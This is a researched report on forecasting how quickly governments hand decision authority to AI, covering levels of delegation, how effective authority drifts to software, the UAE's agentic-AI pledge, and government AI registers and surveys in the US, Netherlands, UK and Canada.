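# Forecasting how fast governments will hand decision authority to AI systems

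## What it means for a government to hand a decision to a machine

Governments have long used software to calculate taxes and pay out benefits. In some, software now also decides cases, and a few governments plan to hand far more of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Forecasting how far and how fast this will go draws on political science research into how policies spread from state to state, the history of government technology, and research on prediction. Definitions come first because forecasters who agree on the facts can still make predictions decades apart if they count different things.

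In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, software can assess an employee's income tax without anyone at the tax office opening the file. A risk-management system, which is a set of programmed checks, goes through the return, and if the checks turn up no reason to involve an official, the software sets the tax and issues the notice. Section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code, which the legal publisher Haufe reprints in *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, allows tax offices to assess "exclusively" by automation unless something about the case calls for an official, such as a remark the taxpayer has entered in the field for that purpose. Under the same section, the decision is made when the machine processing ends, which is when the state's will to issue a fully automated notice counts as formed.

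The software here exercises *decision authority*, the power to settle a case with legal or practical effect rather than just inform whoever settles it. The tax notice is a *consequential decision*, a state decision that changes someone's money, liberty, legal status, safety or access to a service. It is also an *automated decision*, because software made it without human judgement on the individual case.

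Governments can automate decisions without using AI. Social Democratic deputies in Baden-Württemberg's parliament asked the finance ministry about the 18 per cent of tax returns that, as they understood the minister, AI systems were processing. The ministry replied in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) that 18 per cent was the share of 2025 cases processed with no official involved, and that AI played no part in them. Tax staff use AI only for research, summaries and translation, so a forecast that treats the 18 per cent as an AI figure starts from the wrong baseline. University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*, by contrast, describes German tax assessment as fully automated with machine learning since 2017. The ministry's account deserves more weight for Baden-Württemberg because it was answering a direct question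 about its own offices, but it does not cover the other fifteen states.

### Four levels of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees. Take a claim for unemployment benefit from a worker whose factory has just closed.

1. The system informs. Software fetches the worker's employment and contribution records and puts them on a clerk's screen. The clerk works out whether the claim succeeds.
2. The system recommends. Software works out that the worker qualifies, for how long and at what rate. The clerk accepts or changes the result before any letter goes out.
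3. The system decides subject to human review. Software awards or refuses the benefit and sends the letter. An official looks through some of these decisions as a matter of routine (all refusals, say) and can overturn them.
4. The system decides alone. The letter goes out, and no official looks at the case unless the worker objects.

This scale does not count a citizen's appeal as human review. People can appeal most state decisions, so counting appeals would leave the top level almost empty. The German tax notice is therefore at level four.

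The level of automation can vary from case to case within one agency. In Baden-Württemberg, officials were still involved in 82 per cent of tax cases, and the rest were processed without them. HECAT, a European research project on employment services, describes an Estonian unemployment service where caseworkers keep full discretion when using a tool that profiles jobseekers, while software checks benefit applications against databases and decides on entitlements automatically.

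Other writers divide the scale differently, which changes how many decisions count as automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common three-part division in which a human is in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and watching aggregate results). These roughly match levels two to four. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, count any system that holds even partial decision authority, from simple rules to machine learning, so their "algorithmic decision-making" includes much that falls short of an automated decision as defined here. By contrast, *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) places automated tax processing among arrangements in which humans keep primary agency, on the grounds that people wrote the rules and the software only applies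 them. That is a reasonable view of who governs the tax system as a whole, but it is less helpful to a taxpayer whose return no official read. The four levels used here classify decisions from the taxpayer's point of view.

### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

The level describes a procedure but doesn't specify whose judgement determines the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority in firms. *Formal authority* is the right to decide. *Effective authority*, which the paper calls real authority, is actual control over the decision.

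A clerk who must sign every benefit decision holds formal authority, but if she approves 98 of every 100 recommendations, she may have lost effective authority. She may also be reading every file carefully and approving 98 because the software is very good. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether she caught the software's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends re-examining a sample of approvals, among other remedies.

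Polish job centres show how much practice can vary under a single rule. From 2014 they used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help each person could apply for. The designers meant the score as advice and left the final decision to the clerk, so on paper every clerk worked at level two. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer as the "definitive decision-maker", others used the score as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

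The design of a form can shift effective authority toward the official or toward the machine. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool that recommends immigration cases for action. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, objects that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. According to a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, the Home Office answers that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff are free to accept or reject them and are encouraged to reject wrong ones, and that managers set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, because the Home Office is describing formal authority, while Privacy International is objecting to the extra effort it takes an official to disagree.

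UK and US rules both consider how much a person contributes to a decision. The UK's rules on automated decisions apply only where a system makes a significant decision about a person with no *meaningful* human involvement, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, which sets out the three parts of the test. An official who approves the output without thinking about it should therefore not exempt the system. In the US, OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. The definition, as quoted by National Law Review, depends on whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety. OPM, the federal personnel office, applies this to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under its guidance, human oversight alone does not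 exempt a system, but the output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it.

### Why authority drifts

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how effective authority can move while the law stands still. It belongs to principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more. Read the official as the principal and the software as the agent. With probability E the official learns enough about a case to judge it unaided, and then takes the best option, worth B. Otherwise the official depends on the software, which finds an answer with probability e, and that answer is worth on average a fraction α of B. Checking costs effort, g(E). The official's expected payoff is

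E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

and a little more checking adds (1 − αe)·B, to set against the extra effort. Suppose the software finds an answer in half of all cases and its answers are worth 60 per cent of the best option. Extra checking then earns 0.7B. If the software improves until it always has an answer, worth 95 per cent of the best, the gain falls to 0.05B, and a sensible official nearly stops checking. Nobody has been lazy and no statute has changed.

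Overload makes it too hard for a principal to learn enough about each file. Aghion and Tirole show that an ill-informed principal does best to rubber-stamp, because choosing something else risks a worse result. Urgency has much the same effect. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, notes that German officials often have less than 20 minutes for an employee's tax return. As cases grow more complex, g rises and the officials' control shrinks further.

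The model fits software imperfectly. Its agent is a person with private interests who works harder when given more say, whereas any interests behind a government system belong to the ministry that specified it or the company that sold it. More importantly here, the principal in the model knows α, while a real official has to estimate it from experience and gains less experience as checking declines. An official who has stopped checking will be slow to notice if the software gets worse after a change in the law or in the population it serves.

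Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, calls this the verification gap and finds the pattern in imperial China. Emperors kept the final word but could not read everything, so power went to whoever sorted and drafted the papers. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who started as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. Niu argues that AI systems that retrieve documents, rank them and draft recommendations now occupy that position, and that approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The history illustrates the mechanism but does not show the rate at which it affects modern ministries.

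Some evidence of drift in current practice comes from *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), which compared 30 government deployments. In some federal domains algorithmic outputs had become the primary input to decisions, and many state systems acted as gatekeepers to benefits. This qualitative comparison can establish that this happens, but not how often.

### Three things a forecast may be about

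The speed of delegation can mean how quickly the number of adopting governments grows, how quickly they automate new kinds of decision, or how quickly the share of cases settled by machine rises. These can change at very different rates. Germany became an adopter in one step with its 2016 reform, so a count of governments would show no further change there. The reform also opened several kinds of decision to automation at once, since, as Kube points out, legislators put parallel provisions for full automation into the laws on general administration and social benefits. Permission is different from use, and a forecaster should say which one is being predicted. The share of cases has risen slowly: Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025) gives 12.9 per cent of income-tax cases for 2022 and 16.7 per cent for 2024. A forecast in 2016 that Germany would soon automate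 tax assessment would have been right about adoption, even though about five in six returns were still not fully automated eight years later.

The share of cases comes closest to what people usually care about, but it is the hardest figure to get. Even the German federal government releases only the national total, because publishing a state's figure requires that state's consent. Drift complicates the measure further, because a system whose recommendations clerks always accept settles every case in practice but adds nothing to the official share of automated decisions.

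The rest of this report uses four forecasting terms. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the current one to learn from, such as all the countries that tried electronic voting. The *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. Adoption tends to follow an *S-curve*, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off, so adoption that is rising by two percentage points a year may be near the start of its curve or near the end. A *reversal* happens when a system or power is withdrawn after being used on real cases, as when a Dutch court struck down the welfare-fraud system SyRI in 2020. A plan that a minister drops before launch does not count.

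### Why the speed matters

Officials remain responsible for decisions even when software does the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of Australia, where the head of a federal agency must maintain proper systems of risk oversight and every official owes a duty of care and diligence. It also questions whether a constitution that presupposes delegation to human beings permits handing core functions to machines without meaningful oversight. Courts take years to settle such questions, and governments can permit automated decisions sooner. In the UK, new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions, with exceptions, with a general permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The regulator's draft guidance on the new rules, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*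 (2026), followed on 31 March. In May, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Citizens may not know that a decision has been handed to a machine. Taxpayers in Baden-Württemberg learn about automated processing from a general notice on the tax offices' websites, and the law does not require their consent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) discusses an argument by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that automating without repairing procedures weakens people's reasons for accepting an agency's authority. If they are right, how fast agencies develop ways to notify people, explain decisions and hear appeals matters as much as how fast they automate, and a forecast needs to cover both to be of much use to citizens.

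Niu argues that a gradual loss of human control through administration is a more immediate danger than the sudden loss that people who study AI risk have usually worried about, and that it may be hard to see. Across countries from 2016 to 2024, greater state capacity and digitalisation were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, which Niu reads as a sign that competent bureaucracies absorb failures before they become public. The same pattern would appear if competent bureaucracies had fewer failures, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for forecasting because, if failures stay hidden, the scandals that lead governments to withdraw systems will come late or not at all, and forecasts based on past reversals will overestimate how readily future ones happen.

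## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Governments can automate, and fail, without publicity, so a forecaster has to define in advance what will count as an answer. With a good forecast question, two people who disagree about the future can agree, once the date has passed, on which of them was right. Decision analysts check for this by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but refuses to interpret anything. "Will governments hand decisions to AI by 2030?" fails the check, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which governments, which decisions, and whether a decision still counts if a clerk signs it.

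A writer can get a question past the clairvoyant by settling six things in order.

1. The governments. Name them, and say whether the question covers the national, regional or city level.
2. The kind of decision. "Income-tax assessments" works and "tax work" does not. Say whether the question counts kinds of decision or individual cases.
3. The level of delegation, from informing an official up to deciding alone. Say also whether software that follows fixed rules counts, or only AI.
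4. The evidence. Name the publication that will settle the question, and another to fall back on.
5. The date. Give a calendar date by which the thing must be true, and a later one by which the evidence must appear.
6. Missing evidence. Decide beforehand whether silence means "no" or cancels the question.

A question about German income tax is an easy example: "Will German tax offices settle at least 25 per cent of income-tax cases for 2028 with no official involved, according to federal figures published by 31 December 2029?" The share for 2024 was 16.7 per cent. If it kept rising by 1.9 points a year, as it had since 2022, it would reach 24.3 per cent for 2028, so informed people could reasonably disagree about whether it will reach 25. If the government stopped publishing the figure, the question should be cancelled, because the missing data would reveal little about what the tax offices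 had done.

### What the United Arab Emirates has promised

The UAE is a much harder case. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the government to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying the technology was for "autonomous execution and decision-making" and that the government would assess ministers on how quickly they adopted it. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) reports that half of the government's sectors, services and operations "will run on Agentic AI".

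In May the UAE Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams both carry out the change and set the targets and indicators for judging it. Later that month the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, who runs the project, said that his ministry was already using about 140 AI assistants.

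On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a government strategy for agentic AI and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Two days later officials announced the platform's first 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The government had not published the full list by 29 November (CairoScene, *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform*, 2026). Nine companies are helping to train more than 80,000 employees (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026), which is the whole federal workforce by Al Gergawi's count.

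*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's numerical targets. The government wants to cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least 50 per cent, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 per cent. In May, Al Gergawi had talked of making complex decisions ten times faster and 100 per cent more accurate. The government may have lowered its targets by November, or the November figures may cover different work. Nobody can check either set without a baseline, and a percentage improvement in "quality" is hard to interpret even with one.

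Officials also say that people will stay in charge. The project's guiding principle is "human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes agents carrying out and coordinating work while officials set priorities and exercise judgement over consequential matters. This seems to conflict with the April announcement and with a briefing on 12 May, where Sheikh Mohammed heard about models capable of "making decisions independently" (Dubai Protocol Department, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). The two descriptions could both be true if agents decide only minor matters, but then the extent of their authority depends on which matters count as minor.

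In October Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, gave another clue about how much control officials will keep. He described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and decide, so that AI systems and staff can audit them continuously (Khalil 2026, *Omar Al Olama*, an Arabic newspaper report). Auditing a log is different from approving a decision before it takes effect. If staff routinely review the decisions, the agents decide subject to human review. If staff look only when the auditing software raises an alarm, the system decides most cases alone.

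### Half of what, and by when

The 50 per cent has stayed constant since April, but the thing it is a percentage of has not.

| Date (2026) | Source | Half of what | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Dubai Media Office | sectors and services | autonomous execution and decision-making |
| 12 May | Dubai Protocol Department | processes and services | carries out tasks and decides independently |
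| 20 May | Aletihad | operations and services, as separate goals | work moves to agentic models |
| 10 August | ANI | operations, services and tasks | work moves to models driven by agentic AI |
| 14 October | Khalil | federal services | agents deliver the services |
| 27 November | Gokulan | sectors, services and processes | transforms the work |
| 27 November | Ata | operations, procedures and services | supports the models |

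Some of this variation is probably loose drafting or translation, and the April release switches between versions. The wording still matters to anyone who has to settle a question, because nobody can count half of a "sector". Services can be counted if the government publishes a list of them, and tasks could number many thousands. Fast Company Middle East described the target as covering half of federal *entities*, which the government could meet once half of its ministries and agencies each ran a single agent.

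Counting services also gives a different result from counting cases. Suppose a government offers ten services and the two busiest handle 80 per cent of all cases. Moving those two to agents converts 20 per cent of services but 80 per cent of cases. The UAE seems likelier to start with busy services, since its criteria for choosing what to convert include transaction volume and how many people benefit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. By September federal bodies had surveyed their services, operations and tasks, Middle East AI News reported. That survey would supply the missing total if the government published it.

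The deadline is nearly as vague. In April Sheikh Mohammed said that the "defined timeline is two years", which most naturally means 23 April 2028. In October Al Olama spoke of "the coming two years", and in late November Gokulan and Ata both still reported a two-year target, although Gokulan dated its first announcement to April. In June two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, set themselves a higher goal of 75 per cent, also "within two years", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. None of these statements gives an end date, and a reader who counted two years from each one would have moved the deadline by seven months. The best solution is to ask every question twice, with deadlines of 30 April 2028 and 30 November 2028.

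The writer also has to specify the *federal* government. Dubai has its own agent programme, which will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Sheikh Mohammed is both ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE, so news about the two governments is easy to confuse.

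### Four questions in place of one

"Will the UAE meet its target?" can now become four questions. They use residence permits as the named service because each permit requires a decision and the project's first phase covers services for residents. Before publishing the questions, the writer would have to confirm that permit renewal is on the first phase's list.

| Question | What settles it | If there is no evidence |
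|---|---|---|
| Has the Cabinet, a federal minister or the state news agency announced that at least half of federal services or operations have moved to agentic AI? | The announcement. "On track" does not count. | No |
| Do AI agents do some of the work in at least half of federal services, beyond taking the request? | An official count, or else a random sample of 100 services from the federal list | The question lapses |
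| Is there public evidence that an AI agent issues final decisions alone on some residence-permit renewals? | A law, a published policy or the notice that applicants receive | No |
| Is there public evidence that an AI agent alone settles at least half of a year's residence-permit renewals? | Official statistics or an audit report | No |

The announcement could come with little change in who makes decisions. Ministers have a personal stake in adoption, their own teams choose the indicators, and Al Gergawi said in May that he was confident the government would exceed 50 per cent. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that half is achievable "if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services". He thought trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

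The phrase "beyond taking the request" is there because of Mira, a UAE government AI assistant due in March 2027. *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (Al Nowais, 2026) describes it as a tool for raising service standards. Faisal reports that people will be able to type or speak a request without knowing which department handles it, and that all government services will be on Mira before the end of 2027. The Cabinet has made it the exclusive platform for federal services, according to Sky News Arabia's *Cabinet chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid approves Mira, the government personal assistant* (2026). If that schedule holds, a question that counted any contact with an agent would resolve at 100 per cent even if officials still decided every case as they do now.

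With 100 services in the fallback sample and a true share near half, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The sample is large enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 50 but not 45 from 50, so the writer should state in advance that the sample's figure will settle the question.

Asking for *public evidence* makes the permit questions possible to settle, but the forecaster is then predicting disclosure as well as delegation. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an agent will decide some cases alone, and a 50 per cent chance that the government would disclose it if so. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Someone who reads that 20 per cent as the chance of delegation will underestimate it by half. Publishing both factors along with the product helps prevent this mistake.

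Forecasters can also check their answers to these questions against each other. An agent that settles half of all renewals alone must also issue some final decisions alone, so the probability for half of renewals cannot exceed the probability for some. The announcement and the permits don't constrain each other this way, because the government could announce success while officials approve every permit, or let an agent decide permits and still miss the overall target.

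### Faults to look for in other people's questions

Many forecast questions are worded so that an announcement counts as operation. In June the UAE gave 50 federal entities 90 days each to complete what Middle East AI News called a full service launch, but the last of the three phases consisted of defining requirements and drawing up initial execution plans. In September, around the time the 90 days ran out, a ministerial council cleared the projects to move to the next stage, in which entities would launch them. A forecaster who had recorded 50 working services would have counted projects that had not yet launched. It is safer to ask how many cases a system has handled, or whether a member of the public can use it on a given day.

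Assistance often gets counted as authority. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the four agents from May mainly as help for officials, though they sound like replacements. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, the customer-service agent gives staff faster access to information, and the tax agent improves data checks and reviews. The technical-support agent comes closest to running something itself, but it manages IT services and does not make decisions about citizens. All four would count towards a target for services that *use* agents, but on these descriptions none would count towards a target for agents that *decide* cases. The opposite error is to overlook authority that an agent has gained in practice, so a question about effective authority needs evidence on officials' corrections as well as their approvals.

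The last fault is relying on a source that may stop publishing. Al Gergawi chaired a "taskforce" in April, an "executive committee" in May and a "national committee" by November, so a question that depended on a report from any one of them might have been left waiting for a report that never appeared. It is better to accept a statement from any federal body and to name an outside source as well. Secondary pages need checking against the original. The website that carried ANI's August story titled its page "50% Government Ops by 2026", which is two years too early. Writers should also save a dated copy of every page a question relies on, because a government that revises a target may revise the page too.

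## Measuring how much deciding AI already does for governments

A forecaster with a well-written question still needs a starting value for how much deciding machines now do for governments. Germany has such a figure for income tax, but most available numbers measure how much governments use AI, not how much it decides. These numbers come from official lists of AI systems, a survey of public workers, traces of AI writing in documents, and case studies.

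### The US federal inventory

Every year, US federal agencies publish a list of the ways they use or plan to use AI. Each entry describes one "use case", an application of AI to one task. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked three releases and counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025.

Many entries describe systems that agencies have not yet fully deployed or have dropped. About 9 per cent are retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The think tank Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or had not reached deployment. That leaves about a third in regular operation, perhaps 1,100 or 1,200 systems.

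The measured growth rate depends on the baseline and on what agencies choose to report. Brookings reports a rise of 69 per cent in 2025, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105 per cent, because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 instead of 2,133. Much of the rise came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that it had begun reporting research uses it used to leave out. Without NASA, the total grew by 51 per cent. The inventory gained 1,423 entries in 2024 and 1,478 in 2025, but without NASA the 2025 gain falls to about 1,070, which looks like a slowdown. An S-curve fitted to the three yearly totals would mostly reflect changes in reporting.

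The total leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also doesn't count each use of ordinary commercial tools. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify on a form that they use such tools and list a use individually only if it is high-impact. In the resulting file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, but the form had no questions about the data or oversight each use involved.

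The inventory's closest measure of decision authority is the "high-impact" label, which marks uses that meet the "principal basis" test. Brookings counts 445 such uses in 2025, or 12.3 per cent of the total. Only about 227 of them were in operation, and Das and colleagues report that 102 of these, or 44.9 per cent, had no answer on potential impacts. So about 6 per cent of the inventory describes working systems that, by the agencies' own account, serve as a principal basis for important decisions. The label doesn't distinguish a system that recommends from one that decides alone.

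Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had put in the top risk category in 2024, and 44 of them were no longer in it by 2025. Agencies moved 28 of those straight to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18. Another 110 entries in the 2025 inventory are labeled "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", which requires a written justification, and the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Two offices in the same department classified PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, differently, so one of its two entries is labeled high-impact and the other is not.

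Critics blame the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials could answer that question more consistently, but the count would then combine software that fetches a file with software that refuses a claim, so a forecaster would learn less from it about how much authority AI has.

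The 2024 form included a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. More than 60 per cent of the answers were "no". The rest weren't necessarily "yes", because agencies left many questions blank that year, but the share that could act alone was at most about 40 per cent. OMB dropped the question for 2025, so nobody can compare the two years.

AI can influence government decisions without having formal authority over them. The Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims that are likely to succeed so that staff can decide them quickly. A human still makes each decision, but the model has already influenced how long applicants wait.

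The remaining answers are patchy. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of Congress, told fifteen agencies to bring their inventories into line with the guidance. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory still lacked some required risk-management information. Apparent trends can also come from changes in how one agency fills in its forms. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer for the same systems in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89 per cent of the new answers, and another accounted for 84 per cent of those that disappeared.

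### The Dutch, British and Canadian registers

The Dutch register covers algorithms, a wider category than AI. On 5 June 2026 it held 1,450 descriptions, 40 per cent more than in July 2025, while the number of participating organisations rose only from 471 to 513 (Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard*, 2026). Organisations that had already joined probably published most of the new descriptions.

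Much of what government bodies published was probably a backlog of algorithms already in use. A 2025 paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, shows that the tax authority had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and had so far published descriptions of 35, while customs had published all 48 of its descriptions. The health ministry planned to publish some of its impactful algorithms only in 2026, according to another Tweede Kamer paper, and members had told the government they were worried about the slow pace. Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that after two years the register held 2 per cent of the government's impactful algorithms. The estimate depends on a guess at the total number of such algorithms, but if it is even roughly right, the register could grow many times over without any agency adopting anything new. Amsterdam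 has published 69 descriptions and Maastricht none, which probably reflects how diligently each city publishes more than how much software it runs.

The British register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool and its purpose. The register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer of 13 February 2026 reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). It could therefore include both a chatbot that gives out opening hours and a tool that helps assess benefit claims. The register held 59 records in May 2025, and the government had added 53 of them in the year since it made reporting compulsory, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

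The count later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI website. By then the government had met its target of publishing a record for every tool in scope that departments had identified by March 2025. The British list is therefore fairly complete for departments as of that date, but the target did not cover their associated public bodies or tools that departments had failed to identify. An unofficial collection, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, has 136 records from 73 bodies.

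Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, with 409 entries. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees to use and that 39 per cent were in production. The register covers only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. It leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

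The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool with a documented role in processing visa, study-permit and work-permit applications. It does list the border agency's name-matching tool, which draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list, and produces ranked matches and security flags. But the tool's entry has almost no information about how officers review these results, so readers cannot tell from the register whether a flag is advice or in practice decides what happens to the traveller.

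Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for ministers, says the immigration department uses AI to streamline routine, low-risk applications for temporary work permits, passports and temporary residence, but it also omits the number of applications and the role officials play. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) recorded "substantial progress" on it in June.

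Most countries give forecasters even less information. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

### What public workers report

Surveys can cover places that publish no register. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries about three kinds of AI, including generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT) and decision-support AI. The results appeared in November 2026, but the fieldwork dates from March 2025.

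| Region | Have used generative AI at work | Have used decision-support AI | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | 62% | just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 25–32% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 65% | 25–32% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 25–32% | 36% |

The range in the third column covers the US, the EU and the UK together. Personal use exceeds official adoption everywhere, which suggests that workers are starting to use these tools without waiting for their employers.

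Esnaashari and colleagues warn that these percentages don't represent each country's public workforce. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked everything in English. Only 59 respondents were in France. Younger workers use generative AI more, and 52 per cent of the South African respondents were under 30, against 12 per cent of the British. If each age group used it at the survey's average rate for that group, 72 per cent of the South African sample and 66 per cent of the British sample would use it. Age explains about 6 of the 29 points between the two countries, and other differences in who signed up may explain more.

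The figure for decision-support AI would be the most useful one here if the term had been better defined. The survey defined it as systems that "directly support medical decision-making", so a benefits clerk whose software recommends refusing a claim could reasonably have answered that she had never used one. Over half the sample worked in education or healthcare, where few jobs involve deciding tax, benefit or visa cases.

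Government staff mostly use generative AI for office work. More than 70 per cent of users in the survey wrote emails with it, and work directly with the public was the least common use. But a chatbot has effective authority when an official pastes in a case file and adopts its answer. The survey doesn't distinguish that official from a colleague who used the chatbot to tidy up an email. Widespread staff use isn't delegation in itself, though it may create pressure to delegate more.

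Surveys can also miss full automation. When software settles cases alone, there may be no official left to report using it. An agency's measured AI use could therefore fall after it automates a whole line of work.

### Traces in published documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, studied public documents instead of asking governments about their AI use. They collected 3,068 documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, and from 2024 to April 2026, taking up to 100 per year from each of four American and six Chinese sources. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into passages, classifies each one and reports the share that looks machine-written.

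In 2021 the share of AI-assisted writing was near zero in every source, which means the detector rarely mistook ordinary official prose for AI writing. By 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The average share was 7 per cent for the Chinese sources (margin of error 2 to 12) and 5 per cent for the American ones (1 to 11). The share reached 13 per cent for China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, and 10 per cent for *Military Review*, a US Army journal.

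Two American sources close to AI policy, the White House science office and a set of notices in the *Federal Register*, showed no evidence of AI making government decisions. The *Federal Register* set had 86 documents from 2026, but the science office had published only five, too few to conclude much.

The method is cheap, and outsiders can repeat it every month. It also covers parts of government that are exempt from inventories, such as the US military. But writers can evade detectors by rewording text, and there are few independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text. Pangram also helped fund the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan cite outside evaluations that rate it the best commercial detector.

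The bigger limitation for this purpose is that the method detects text drafted by AI, which doesn't show whether AI made a decision. An army essay polished by a chatbot doesn't decide anyone's case, and the detector would miss a tax notice generated by fixed rules. Applying the method to published rulings on individual cases, such as tribunal decisions, would come closer to measuring decision authority, but a judge might still have reached the outcome alone and used AI only for the wording.

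### Case studies

Case studies can describe who decides, which the other measures mostly can't. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* sorted its 30 federal, state and city deployments by purpose. "Control" systems detect violations, impose sanctions or restrict access, while "support" systems widen access to services or reduce administrative work. Federal agencies tended to use control systems and cities tended to use support systems, with states in between.

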